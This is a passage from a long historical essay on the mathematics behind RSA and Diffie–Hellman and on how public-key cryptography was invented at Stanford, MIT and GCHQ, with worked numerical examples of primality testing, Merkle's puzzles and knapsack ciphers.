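GE decrypts correctly, but sending it could reveal Bob's key. It encrypts to 1,692, which is 36 × 47, so Eve could run Euclid's algorithm on 1,692 and 2,773, get 47, and use it to work out Bob's secret exponent. With two primes of a hundred digits, the chance that a random message reveals the key this way is below one in 10^98.

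The same proof covers signatures, because the order of the exponents doesn't matter. Bob signs by applying the exponent 157 first, and anyone who checks the signature applies 17 afterwards.

### Finding two large primes

In 1978 Rivest and colleagues recommended using primes of 100 digits, and finding them by picking odd 100-digit numbers at random until one turned out to be prime. Nobody could look up primes that large in a table, and a published list would be useless for choosing secret primes.

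The prime number theorem predicts about how many random numbers a user must test to find a large prime. Near a large number N, roughly one number in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 10^100 that is one in 230, so a user who tests only odd numbers should expect about 115 attempts.

Each attempt requires testing whether the number is prime. Dividing by every smaller prime would take far too long at this size, but Fermat's theorem gives a faster test. If b is prime, then a^(b−1) = 1 (mod b) for every a from 1 to b − 1, so if any such a gives another result, b is not prime. For Bob's modulus, 2^2,772 = 1,088 (mod 2,773), which proves that 2,773 is composite without finding its factors, 47 and 59.

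However, some composite numbers pass this test for every a that shares no factor with them. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. The American mathematician Robert Carmichael drew attention to such numbers in 1910.

Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen published a stricter test in 1977, and the RSA paper adopted it. The test uses the power a^((b−1)/2). For a prime b, this power is always 1 or −1 (that is, b − 1), because its square is 1. Euler had found that it is 1 if a is the remainder of some square on division by b, and −1 if not. The Jacobi symbol, J(a, b), gives the same answer for a prime b by a different calculation, with no large powers. The tester computes both, and if they differ, b is composite.

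The calculation of the Jacobi symbol resembles Euclid's algorithm. One repeatedly swaps the two numbers and replaces the larger with its remainder. The rule for swapping is quadratic reciprocity, the theorem about squares that Hardy admired so much. For odd numbers with no common factor, J(a, b) = J(b, a), except that the sign changes if both leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Take 5 and the Diffie–Hellman modulus, 23:

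J(5, 23) = J(23, 5) = J(3, 5) = J(5, 3) = J(2, 3) = −1

The last step uses a separate rule for even numbers. The half-way power is 5^11 ≡ 22 ≡ −1 (mod 23), which matches the symbol, so 23 passes, as every prime must. For 561 and a = 5, the symbol is 1 but the half-way power is 5^280 ≡ 67 (mod 561), so 561 fails.

Any composite b fails the test for at least half of the possible values of a, so it would pass 100 random choices of a with probability at most 1 in 2^100. Rivest and colleagues thought this negligible, and added that if a composite were used by mistake, the receiver would probably notice that messages were not decrypting properly. They estimated that a fast computer could find a 100-digit prime in a minute or two.

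They also advised choosing p and q that differ in length by a few digits, and making sure that p − 1 and q − 1 each have a large prime factor. Their own small example shows why p and q should not be too close in size. Fermat's shortcut, which took 56 attempts on Jevons's number, factors Bob's on the first: 53^2 − 2,773 = 36 = 6^2, so the factors are 53 − 6 = 47 and 53 + 6 = 59.

### Where the ingredients came from

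Most of the mathematics above was very old when the RSA paper appeared.

| Ingredient | Author and date | Question that led to it | Use in the two schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's algorithm | Euclid, about 300 BC | What is the largest number that divides two given numbers? | Computing one RSA exponent from the other |
| Repeated squaring | Pingala, about 200 BC | How many patterns of long and short syllables can a line of verse have? | Computing large powers |
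| Chinese remainder theorem | Sunzi, 3rd to 5th century; Qin Jiushao, 1247 | Which number leaves given remainders when divided by several others? | Faster RSA decryption |
| Fermat's little theorem | Fermat, 1640 | Which numbers of the form 2^n − 1 are prime? | Proof that RSA decrypts; testing primes |
| Euler's theorem | Euler, 1763 | What takes the place of p − 1 when the modulus is not prime? | Choosing the RSA exponents |
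| Primitive roots | Euler, 1770s; proof by Gauss, 1801 | Do the powers of some number reach every remainder? | The base in Diffie–Hellman |
| Quadratic reciprocity | Euler and Legendre; proof by Gauss, 1801 | Which numbers are remainders of squares? | Computing the Jacobi symbol |
| Jacobi symbol | Jacobi, 1837 | Can one answer that question without factoring? | Testing primes |
| Prime number theorem | Gauss and Legendre, 1790s; proof by Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin, 1896 | How quickly do the primes thin out? | Predicting the length of the search |
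| Solovay–Strassen test | Solovay and Strassen, 1977 | Can random choices make testing for primes fast? | Testing primes |

Fermat was looking for perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors. For example, 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14. Euclid had proved that whenever 2^n − 1 is prime, multiplying it by 2^(n−1) gives a perfect number. For n = 3 this is 7 × 4 = 28. In 1640 Bernard Frénicle de Bessy, an official at the Paris mint, challenged Fermat to find a perfect number of twenty digits or more, so Fermat wanted to know whether numbers like 2^37 − 1 were prime.

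The number 2^37 − 1 is 137,438,953,471, and dividing it by every small prime would have been tedious. Fermat's theorem rules out nearly all of them. If a prime q divides 2^37 − 1, the powers of 2 (mod q) return to 1 after 37 steps, and no sooner, because 37 is prime. By the theorem, they also return to 1 after q − 1 steps, so 37 must divide q − 1. Since q is odd, q − 1 is even, so 74 must divide it too. The first numbers that are one more than a multiple of 74 are 75, 149 and 223. The first is not prime and the second does not divide 2^37 − 1, but 223 does. Fermat sent Frénicle the general theorem in October 1640 without a proof, saying he feared it would be too long. Euler published a proof a century later.

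No one has found a practical use for perfect numbers. Fermat's theorem is about as pure a product of curiosity as any in the history of mathematics, and RSA came 337 years after his letter.

The Chinese remainder theorem has a more mixed history. Sunzi posed it as a puzzle, asking for a number that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7 respectively. The smallest answer is 23. Qin Jiushao worked out a general method in 1247 and applied it to calendars, because astronomers wanted to know when several cycles of different lengths had last begun together. Even Gauss, when he reached the theorem in 1801, mentioned that it could identify a year from its place in three traditional cycles. By the definition Hardy later used, the theorem had been useful for centuries.

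Gauss also worked with the discrete logarithm, which he called the index, and he printed a table of indices for prime moduli below 100. In 1839 Jacobi published one that went up to 1,000. Both wanted the tables to save labour, as navigators did with ordinary logarithms, because adding two indices is easier than multiplying two remainders. A cryptographer, by contrast, has to pick a modulus so large that nobody could compile such a table.

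### Correctness, speed and secrecy

A public-key scheme must produce the right answer, produce it quickly and keep it secret from everyone else. The old theorems contribute much more to some of these requirements than to others.

In Diffie–Hellman, Alice and Bob end up with the same key because (g^a)^b = (g^b)^a. This is school algebra and would hold even if the modulus were not prime, so it doesn't depend on any theorem of Fermat, Euler or Gauss. In Hardy's terms, this part of the scheme is trivial mathematics. Choosing a primitive root for g matters only because it gives Eve more keys to search.

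RSA decryption recovers the original message because of Fermat's little theorem and the fact, known to Euclid, that a number divisible by two different primes is divisible by their product. Euler's theorem proves the same result more neatly for nearly all messages. So RSA depends on what Hardy called real mathematics, though the part it needs takes half a page to prove.

Speed takes more theorems. Without repeated squaring, Bob could not raise a 200-digit number to a 200-digit power before the end of the universe. With it he needs at most about 1,330 multiplications. Euclid's algorithm, the prime number theorem and the primality test all belong here too. The Chinese remainder theorem does as well, though the 1978 paper doesn't use it in this way. Bob can decrypt 948 separately for each of his primes:

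- 948 = 8 (mod 47), and Fermat's theorem lets him cut the exponent from 157 to its remainder when divided by 46, which is 19. He computes 8^19 = 27 (mod 47).
- 948 = 4 (mod 59), and the exponent falls to 41, the remainder of 157 when divided by 58. He computes 4^41 = 35 (mod 59).

By the Chinese remainder theorem, only one number from 0 to 2,772 leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 47 and 35 when divided by 59. That number is 920. With large primes, decrypting modulo each prime and combining the two remainders takes about a quarter of the work of decrypting modulo their product, and most RSA software now does it this way.

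Quadratic reciprocity, the most admired theorem in the table, turned out to be unnecessary for testing whether a number is prime. Michael Rabin, building on work by Gary Miller, developed a test that is simpler and catches composites more often, and programmers soon preferred it. It needs no Jacobi symbol because it relies on the fact that, modulo a prime, only 1 and −1 square to 1. Levinson's error-correcting codes, some of which use reciprocity directly, are a better example of the theorem's use.

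None of these theorems shows that either scheme is secure. Rivest and colleagues could prove only that some ways of breaking RSA are no easier than factoring. If Eve learned Bob's secret number, 2,668, she could calculate the sum of his primes, 2,773 − 2,668 + 1 = 106, and the square of their difference, 106^2 − 4 × 2,773 = 144. The primes would then differ by 12, so they would have to be 47 and 59. Finding 2,668 is therefore no easier than factoring 2,773. By a theorem of Miller's, finding the secret exponent is no easier either.

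But Eve can read a message without the exponent if she finds a number whose seventeenth power is 948 (mod 2,773), and there might be some way to do that without factoring anything. Rivest and colleagues suspected, but could not prove, that any general method of breaking RSA would also yield a fast way to factor. They invited readers to try to break the system. Similarly, anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can break Diffie and Hellman's key exchange, but Diffie and Hellman had no proof that an eavesdropper has to compute them. Each scheme thus rests on two unproved assumptions, that a certain problem is hard and that breaking the scheme requires solving it.

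The NSA's advice of December 2026 has made people look harder at those assumptions. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noted that the agency told its readers to look for outdated Diffie–Hellman settings and several elliptic curves, but accepted RSA with a large enough modulus as a stopgap. He added that nobody should have been using those Diffie–Hellman settings anyway. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argued in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that if RSA is still acceptable, AI systems have probably made no progress on factoring, unless they have proved that it is hard. This is hard to reconcile with Matthew Prince's warning about RSA, quoted by Tsai. Prince had a briefing, while Valsorda and Bellovin were inferring from the advisory, but he may have been erring on the side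 of caution.

The theorems, including Fermat's, are true whether or not factoring is hard. If someone found a fast way to factor, RSA would still decrypt every message correctly, but an eavesdropper could decrypt the messages too.

### What Hardy's generation added

For the number theory in their paper, Rivest and colleagues cited a single textbook, Niven and Zuckerman's *An Introduction to the Theory of Numbers*. They cited it for the theorem of Fermat and Euler, the totient, the prime number theorem and the Jacobi symbol. Hardy could have taught most of this. In 1938, two years before the *Apology*, he and E. M. Wright had published a textbook with the same title, which proves Fermat's theorem, Euler's theorem and quadratic reciprocity.

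The clearest exception to the material's old age is the prime number theorem, which was proved in 1896, when Hardy was 19. RSA barely needs it, because in the early 1850s the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev had proved weaker limits on how many primes there are, which guarantee that a search for a 100-digit prime takes at most about 130 attempts on average. A programmer who knew neither result could run the search and count the attempts.

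Hardy spent much of his career on the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how far the distribution of primes departs from the pattern that the prime number theorem describes. The hypothesis is connected with RSA through tests for primes. In the mid-1970s Miller found a fast test that makes no random choices and is never wrong, provided that a generalised form of the hypothesis is true. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of that form, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the computer-checked version passed his own checks without an error.

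So Miller's test now has a guarantee, but cryptographers have little reason to use it. Three Indian computer scientists, Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, had already found a fast and certain test in 2002 that does not depend on the hypothesis. For a 100-digit number, the usual form of Miller's test also requires trying every base up to about 106,000, whereas Rivest and his colleagues considered 100 random bases enough.

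Hardy's own work comes closest to these schemes in the choice of the prime modulus p for Diffie–Hellman. If p − 1 has only small prime factors, Eve can find discrete logarithms quickly. A common precaution is to choose p so that (p − 1)/2 is also prime, such as p = 23, where (p − 1)/2 = 11. In 1923 Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published a conjecture that predicts how often such pairs of primes occur. Around 10^100, it predicts roughly one pair for every 20,000 odd numbers. A programmer can use the formula to estimate how long the search for a suitable p will take, but it doesn't make the search faster.

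## How public keys were invented at Stanford and MIT

Apart from fast tests for primes, the mathematics in these schemes had been in textbooks for decades by 1970. Almost nobody had asked whether two strangers could agree on a secret while an enemy listened, except a few people at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, who kept their answers secret. The earliest open record of the question comes from Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley who knew no cryptography and needed a topic for a term project.

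### A rejected term project

In the autumn of 1974 Merkle was taking a course in computer security. He knew that one-way functions could protect passwords even if an intruder copied everything on the computer. Merkle recalls in *The development of Public Key Cryptography* that encryption keys were different, because users whose keys had leaked needed new ones. He wondered whether a computer and a user at a distant terminal could agree on new keys over the ordinary line between them, even if an enemy was listening and already knew everything stored at both ends.

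Merkle set out to prove that two parties could not regain secrecy over an insecure channel after a break-in. In *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels (1974)*, a collection of his early drafts with an interview, Merkle (2002) says he failed to find a proof and began to doubt that there was one. Both parties would have to make random choices after the break-in, since otherwise the enemy could predict everything they did. He found a method within a few days.

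*Project Proposal* (Merkle, 1974) describes the first version under the heading "Guessing". Both sites guess keywords at random, apply a one-way function to each guess and send each other the results. When two results match, both sites know the keyword and the enemy does not. Suppose there are a million million possible keywords and one site has sent the results of a million guesses. Each guess by the other site then has one chance in a million of matching, so a match should come after about a million tries, while the enemy has to search through the million million keywords.

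Merkle soon replaced guessing with puzzles. A puzzle is a message encrypted with a deliberately short key, so that anyone can read it by trying every key. In the version that Merkle (1978), in *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, finally published, Alice and Bob proceed as follows:

- Alice makes n puzzles and sends them all to Bob. Each contains an identifying number and a long random key, and takes about n units of work to solve.
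- Bob picks one puzzle at random, solves it, and sends its identifying number back to Alice in the open.
- Alice looks up the key that she put in that puzzle, so both of them now have it.

Eve hears the identifying number, but it was inside the puzzle, so she can't tell which puzzle Bob solved. On average she has to solve half of the n puzzles, at n units of work each, for a total of n²/2. If n is 1,000, Alice and Bob each do about 1,000 units of work and Eve does 500,000.

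*The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) gives timings for a million puzzles. A fast line of the period could carry them in about a minute. Bob would need about another minute to solve one, trying 10,000 keys a second. Eve would have to solve half a million puzzles at half a million tries each, which at the same speed takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days. That is long enough to protect a login, but not a long-term secret.

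None of this uses number theory. Any strong cipher will do, and Merkle invited readers to choose their own. His method is weak because Eve's work grows only as the square of Alice's and Bob's, and because Alice has to transmit every puzzle. In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002), a reprint of a 1978 article, Martin Hellman estimated that breaking a message should cost a billion times as much as sending it, which would take about a billion puzzles. The communication lines of the day limited users to about 10,000. Hellman still called Merkle's method the most solid of those then known, because he thought it extremely doubtful that anyone would find a better way to break it. Merkle conjectured that a method existed in which Eve's work grew exponentially, and asked readers to look for it.

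Merkle's teacher, Lance Hoffman, did not understand the proposal. Merkle rewrote it, but Hoffman still told him to work on data compression, so Merkle dropped the course and kept working on the problem. Another Berkeley teacher, Robert Fabry, told him to publish it and "win fame and fortune". Merkle sent it to a leading computing journal in August 1975. The editor's rejection letter, Graham (1975), enclosed a report by an experienced cryptographer, who wrote that the paper was "not in the mainstream of present cryptography thinking". The editor was also troubled that Merkle cited no earlier work, although there was none to cite. The journal published the paper in April 1978, after a later referee complained that the idea was simple and the paper much too long.

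Merkle's question was practical and arose in a course on a practical subject, but nobody wanted the answer, and his instructor assigned him a different problem. Merkle describes staring at the ceiling and thinking that the problem looked interesting. His motive sounds closer to curiosity than to a sense of mission, even though his subject was highly applied.

### Two problems and a misunderstanding

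Whitfield Diffie began to think about what a private telephone call would require in 1965, when a friend told him, wrongly, that the NSA encrypted the calls inside its own building. In *Q&A*, an interview with Hellman in *Communications of the ACM*, he describes his outlook as countercultural and says that to him, a secure call was one that nobody else in the world could understand. He found a second problem in 1970, when the artificial intelligence researcher John McCarthy presented a paper about buying and selling through terminals at home. Paper signatures work because they are hard to copy, but a computer can copy any data exactly, so Diffie wondered what could replace them.

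Diffie calls public-key cryptography the child of these two problems "and a misunderstanding". The misunderstanding was his own. He believed that the whole attraction of cryptography was not having to trust anyone outside the conversation, so he did not think of the conventional remedy, a central office that shares a key with each user. A burglar could steal the office's keys, or a subpoena could force the office to hand them over. Because a central office does work, someone less suspicious might have settled for one and not looked for another solution.

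Hellman came to cryptography from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. In another interview, Computer History Museum's *Martin Hellman* (2011), he names three influences. The first was David Kahn's history of codes, *The Codebreakers*. The second was a year at IBM, where he had lunch with the cipher designer Horst Feistel and concluded from the company's spending that businesses would need encryption. The third was a paper by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which showed him that cryptography belonged to his field.

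Diffie visited IBM in the summer of 1974. A mathematician there was under a secrecy order and could tell him little, but suggested he look up Hellman at Stanford. Hellman set aside half an hour, and they talked until about eleven that night. He then found a small sum in a research grant to keep Diffie at Stanford.

In March 1975 the US National Bureau of Standards proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a conventional cipher for government and business. Diffie and Hellman thought its key was too short, and within months they were convinced that the NSA had wanted it short enough to break. That led them to think about a subtler weakness, a trapdoor cipher that only its designer could break. Hellman regards public keys as a small step from there, with the trapdoor given to each user instead of to the agency.

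Diffie took that step in May 1975, while trying to combine two existing ways of proving identity:

- A military radar sends an aircraft a random challenge, and a friendly aircraft encrypts it with a secret key and sends it back. An eavesdropper learns nothing reusable, because the next challenge will be different. But an enemy who captures a radar gets the key.
- A computer that stores passwords only in one-way form is safe from a thief who steals the list, but not from an eavesdropper who overhears a password.

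Diffie wanted protection against both the eavesdropper and the thief. The challenger would have to ask questions that it could not answer itself, but whose answers it could check. A one-way function with a trapdoor would make this possible. The challenger picks a value, and only the person who knows the trapdoor can find the input that produces it. Anyone can then check the answer by running the function forwards. If the challenge is a message, the answer serves as a signature on it. A few days later Diffie saw that the same function could also be used to send secret messages.

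The military had paid for one of these two ingredients, through the work on the radar problem that Feistel's group began at a US Air Force research centre in 1952. The other came from Roger Needham at Cambridge, who wanted to protect the passwords of a shared computer. Diffie therefore got the idea of a trapdoor function from two pieces of security engineering, without using number theory. He did not know of any function that behaved this way.

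### Candidates for a one-way function

Before they thought of trapdoors, Diffie and Hellman had collected three main candidates for ordinary one-way functions. John Gill, a colleague in electrical engineering at Stanford, suggested raising a number to a power in modular arithmetic. Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist, pointed out that multiplying two primes is easy but factoring the product is very hard. Diffie picked the third candidate, the knapsack problem, from a textbook on computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. The knapsack problem is to find which numbers on a list add up to a given total.

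By the standards of complexity theory, the knapsack problem looked like the best basis for a public-key cipher. It is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is quick to check and that a fast general method for solving it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nobody had shown this for factoring or discrete logarithms. But Diffie and Hellman noticed that NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases of a problem, and a cipher is useful only if nearly every case is hard.

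They also credited suggestions from outside Stanford. George Purdy had proposed a one-way function based on polynomials of very high degree. Leslie Lamport, of Massachusetts Computer Associates, showed them how to sign a message with any one-way function. To sign one binary digit, the sender chooses two secret random numbers and publishes the function's output for each. She later reveals the first number to sign a 0, or the second to sign a 1. Anyone can check the revealed number against the published outputs, and nobody can forge the other one. A message of a thousand digits needs two thousand secret numbers, and the signature is about a hundred times as long as the message. Like Merkle's puzzles, Lamport's signatures solved part of the problem without number theory, but inefficiently.

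In December 1975 Diffie and Hellman wrote a first paper on public keys and sent out copies. One reached Peter Blatman, a Berkeley student who knew Merkle. On 7 February 1976 Merkle wrote to Hellman, enclosing his own paper and saying he was glad to find "someone else who is interested in the problem". Merkle's problem was narrower than Diffie's. He wanted only a way to agree on a key, and his puzzles showed that this doesn't require a trapdoor.

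### Exponents in the right order

Gill's suggestion led to a solution to Merkle's version. Hellman described the steps in his notes for a talk, *The Evolution of Public Key Cryptography* (1999). He and his student Stephen Pohlig first used powers to build a conventional cipher. With modulus 23 and secret key 3, a sender encrypts the number 5 as 5^3 = 125 ≡ 10 (mod 23). The receiver raises 10 to the power 15, again modulo 23, and gets back 5, because 3 × 15 = 45, which is one more than a multiple of 22. An eavesdropper who knows that 5 became 10 still has to compute a discrete logarithm to find the key.

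This is very close to RSA, but it can't serve as a public-key cipher, because anyone who knows the exponent 3 and the modulus 23 can subtract 1 from 23 and work out the decryption exponent, 15.

Hellman then tried treating the power as a public key and the exponent as a secret one. Take the earlier example with modulus 23, in which Alice's secret exponent is 6, Bob's is 15, and they have sent each other 8 and 19. Each of them has to combine a secret number with a received one so that both get the same answer. Hellman's notes list three ways to do it:

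| Rule | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the secret number by the received one | 6 × 19 = 22 | 15 × 8 = 5 |
| Raise the secret number to the power of the received one | 6^19 = 18 | 15^8 = 4 |
| Raise the received number to the power of the secret one | 19^6 = 2 | 8^15 = 2 |

Only the last rule gives a shared key. According to Diffie, Hellman found it early one morning in May 1976 and telephoned him at once, and Diffie realised as he listened that he had been close to the idea for some time. Hellman has since argued for the name Diffie–Hellman–Merkle, because the scheme is a better solution to the problem Merkle had posed. He also argues that, as far as anyone then knew, it was the exponential method Merkle had conjectured.

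Diffie was working that morning on *New Directions in Cryptography*, a paper for an engineering journal whose editor had asked Hellman for it before either man had thought of public keys. They added the key exchange, and the paper reached the journal on 3 June. Hellman says they wrote its opening line, which announces a revolution in cryptography, before they had a practical scheme.

The published paper solved Merkle's problem but left most of Diffie's open. It defined a public-key cryptosystem by what the two keys must do, and showed that any such system would also produce signatures. It offered only sketches of an actual system. In one, the public key is a matrix, a square table of n × n binary digits, and the secret key is the matrix that undoes it. Encrypting a message takes about n² steps, but anyone can work out the secret matrix in about n³, so a spy has to do only about n times as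 much work as an honest user. Diffie and Hellman called the example "unfortunately useless". They also imagined a program that would turn clear instructions into ones too confusing to reverse, but they didn't have one.

Diffie and Hellman described the problem as "still largely open" and encouraged outsiders to try it, pointing out that amateurs had invented most new kinds of cipher. One such amateur was Thomas Jefferson, whose system was still in use in the Second World War.

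### The search at MIT

Diffie and Hellman's "New Directions in Cryptography" reached MIT in the autumn of 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman wrote that it "motivated our research", because it had presented the concept without a practical way of carrying it out. They therefore had something like a specification to work from. They needed a trapdoor function, and to produce signatures they had to be able to apply encryption and decryption in either order. Their own paper opens with electronic mail, which they expected to replace paper mail and wanted to be private and signed.

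In *On the growth of cryptography*, a lecture at MIT, Rivest (2026) says that Shamir and Adleman belonged to the mathematics department and he to electrical engineering and computer science, but all three had offices in the same computer science laboratory. Adleman's doctorate, on number theory in computational complexity, doesn't fit neatly into either field, although people often describe him as the mathematician and the other two as computer scientists.

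Rivest, Shamir and Adleman differed more in their roles than in their backgrounds. Rivest says that he and Shamir proposed many methods and that Adleman broke most of them. Diffie gives a similar account, but says that Shamir both proposed methods and broke them. Adleman's part is easy to undervalue because published papers don't list failed attempts. But the three had no way to prove a scheme secure, so their best test was to have one of them try to break it in private.

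In February 1977 they went skiing. Shamir remembers solving the problem on the way down a slope, but at the bottom he could no longer recall the solution.

Another idea came closer. It used a function that shuffles a set of numbers, so that applying it enough times returns every number to where it started. If this takes 1,000 applications and only Bob knows that number, he can tell everyone to encrypt by applying the function 300 times, and he can decrypt by applying it another 700. Anyone who doesn't know the total can't work out the 700. Rivest labels this idea "almost there". It still needed a function whose total could be kept secret and a fast way to apply it a huge number of times.

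RSA has a secret of just this kind. The successive powers of a message M (mod 2,773) return to M after 2,668 steps, and repeated squaring is the shortcut. Bob knows the number 2,668 because he knows that 2,773 is 47 × 59. Pohlig and Hellman's cipher used a prime modulus, such as 23, so anyone could find the corresponding number, 22, by subtracting 1. Finding 2,668 from 2,773 requires the factors, so replacing the prime modulus with a product of two primes turns their cipher into a public-key system. The researchers at Stanford had Knuth's remark about factoring and a cipher based on powers, but they did not combine the two.

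Rivest traces the discovery to a Seder, the Passover meal, in April 1977. He credits wine, factoring and permutation polynomials, which are formulas that shuffle the remainders for a given modulus without repeating any. Raising to the power 17 (mod 2,773) is an example. The RSA paper cites a January 1977 article by Joel Brawley and Jack Levine on using such polynomials in ciphers. Levine had anticipated Hill's cipher.

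Diffie dates the discovery to May, which cannot be right because the journal recorded receiving the paper on 4 April. Passover began on the evening of 2 April that year, so if Rivest's memory of the dinner is accurate, the last step and the first draft took about two days, after several months of failures.

### Knapsacks and scrambled codes

RSA was not the only answer to the open problem. Later in 1976 Merkle, who had joined Hellman's group, began to build a trapdoor into the knapsack problem. Hellman gives a small example. Bob starts with a secret list:

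171, 197, 459, 1,191, 2,410

Each number is larger than the sum of the earlier ones, which makes the problem easy. If the total is 3,798, it must include 2,410, because the other four add up to only 2,018. That leaves 1,388, which must include 1,191 for the same reason, and the remaining 197 is itself one of the numbers.

Bob hides this pattern. He multiplies each number by 2,550 and keeps the remainder on division by 8,443. The result is his public key:

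5,457, 4,213, 5,316, 6,013, 7,439

To send the binary digits 01011, Alice adds the second, fourth and fifth numbers and sends the total, 17,665. Bob multiplies it by 3,950, which undoes the multiplication by 2,550, and gets 3,798 (mod 8,443). He then solves the easy problem. Eve has to find which of the published numbers add up to 17,665. With five numbers there are only 32 possibilities, but with a hundred there are more than 10^30.

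The knapsack scheme was much faster than RSA and seemed at least as safe. Hellman estimated that breaking a knapsack of 200 numbers would take about 10^30 operations by the best methods known in 1978. Factoring a number of 200 binary digits would take about 2 × 10^11, or three days on a computer doing a million operations a second. He warned that he could not tell whether factoring was really easier or people had just studied it more.

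Merkle was confident enough to post a note at his office offering $100 to anyone who broke the scheme. Shamir won it in 1982. Using new work by the Dutch mathematician Hendrik Lenstra, he found a way to turn the public list back into an easy one. The easy list might not be the one Bob had started with, but it would decrypt his messages. At a conference that summer, Adleman used an Apple II home computer to break a knapsack in front of an audience. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a version with several layers of disguise. In 1984 Ernie Brickell broke one with forty layers in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer, and Merkle paid.

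The knapsack problem is still NP-complete, and none of these attacks solved it in general. They worked because Bob's list was an easy case in disguise, a danger Diffie and Hellman had pointed out in 1976. The knapsack system had the best theoretical support of the three original candidates, but it was the first to fail.

Robert McEliece of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California based his scheme on error-correcting codes and published it in 1978 in a progress report for the network of antennas that communicates with spacecraft. Bob chooses one of the many Goppa codes, which are named after the Russian mathematician Valery Goppa and have a fast method for correcting errors. He publishes a scrambled version of it. Alice encodes her message with the scrambled code and then flips some of the digits at random. Bob can undo the scrambling and correct the errors. Eve sees what looks like an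 arbitrary code, and correcting errors in arbitrary codes is another NP-complete problem.

McEliece's scheme uses polynomials over finite fields, as Levinson's codes do, and does not depend on factoring or discrete logarithms. It encrypts quickly, but each public key takes about a million bits, compared with roughly 500 for RSA at the time. In 1988 Diffie thought nobody had even considered using it. He also saw a "frightening structural similarity" to the knapsacks, since both schemes disguise an easy case of an NP-complete problem. Despite this resemblance, McEliece's scheme, with larger keys than he proposed, reached the last round of the contest that the US standards agency opened in 2016 for encryption able to withstand quantum computers.

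### Who paid, and who objected

*New Directions in Cryptography* acknowledges partial support from National Science Foundation (NSF) grant ENG 10173. The RSA paper names NSF grant MCS76-14294 and a grant from the Office of Naval Research, and thanks Xerox for the use of its text-editing equipment. Merkle's paper names no funder.

These lines show who funded the work but not what the funders thought they were supporting. In *Work on Cryptography*, Hellman says that for several years his research money was for more usual topics in information theory, and that he did cryptography in "what little time I could call my own". He did not yet feel ready to apply for a cryptography grant. This describes the early 1970s better than 1976, by which time he had a grant he could acknowledge in a cryptography paper.

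In his history of the dispute between the Stanford researchers and the NSA, Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the NSA was reviewing NSF proposals that touched on its work, and that it approved Rivest's proposal for the RSA grant. An internal NSA history later complained that the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". When Adleman applied to the NSF in 1979, the NSA offered to fund the work instead. Adleman feared that the NSA would classify his results, protested, and eventually got NSF funding.

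Almost all of Hellman's colleagues told him he was foolish to work on cryptography. They said the NSA had an enormous budget and decades of experience, so he would find nothing new, and that the government would classify anything he did find. He answered the first objection by saying that secret knowledge didn't help the public, but he had no good answer to the second.

In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the IEEE, which had published Hellman's papers, that it might be breaking arms export law. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. On the lawyer's advice, Hellman presented two papers at a conference that October in place of Merkle and Pohlig, who stood silently beside him.

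All this makes "mission-driven" an awkward label. In debates about funding, it usually describes an agency paying people to solve a problem it has. The NSA, the agency responsible for cryptography in the United States, had not yet noticed the problem these academics were working on. Bobby Ray Inman, who became its director in 1977, recalled that apart from governments, the only early buyers of encryption were drug dealers. He went to California to find out why academics cared about it, and learned that they were trying to protect commercial computers.

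However, work is no less mission-driven when the person who states a practical problem also sets out to solve it. The Stanford and MIT researchers all started with a practical problem rather than a theorem in need of a use. Diffie had wanted private telephone calls for ten years before he knew how to provide them. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took their problem from Diffie and Hellman's paper, and that problem had come from the needs of business.

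Hellman's own testimony complicates this. He writes that something drew him to cryptography "in a way that defies rational explanation", and that his arguments for it were rationalisations of what he was going to do anyway. This sounds like curiosity, but he was recalling it decades later and likes to attribute his successes to foolishness, so his account has to be weighed against what he wrote and did at the time. The introduction about business networks could also be a rationalisation, since authors write introductions to justify their work. But Hellman says that when he and Diffie published in 1976, they expected commercial encryption to be a big business within five years, or ten at most. Although it took about twenty, their forecast shows that they had a use in mind.

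## The same discovery inside British intelligence

GCHQ had already made most of these discoveries in secret. James Ellis, who worked in its communications security group (CESG), asked in 1969 whether two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, five years before Merkle asked the same question at Berkeley. By November 1973 a colleague had answered with a cipher almost identical to RSA. They called the idea non-secret encryption, and the researchers at Stanford and MIT knew nothing about it. Their work is the closest thing to an independent repeat of the academic discovery, made in a government agency with a practical problem to solve.

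### Noise on the line

Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, starts with the "headache" of managing keys for the armed forces in the 1960s. Cocks, the colleague who found the cipher, says in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that the forces were giving encryption equipment to ever lower ranks, and that someone had to deliver, guard and destroy the keys for every device. Singh (1999) says in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that senior officers foresaw a radio for every soldier and asked Ellis to look into the problem at the beginning of 1969. Ellis asked whether the two sides needed to share a secret at all, though even cutting the cost of delivering keys by a tenth would have been useful.

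At first he assumed, like everyone else, that they did. If the recipient knows nothing that the eavesdropper doesn't, it is hard to see how only the recipient could read a message. He changed his mind after finding an October 1944 report from Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its unnamed author proposed protecting a telephone call by having the recipient put loud random noise on the line while the other person spoke. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the recipient, who had generated the noise, could subtract it and hear the speech.

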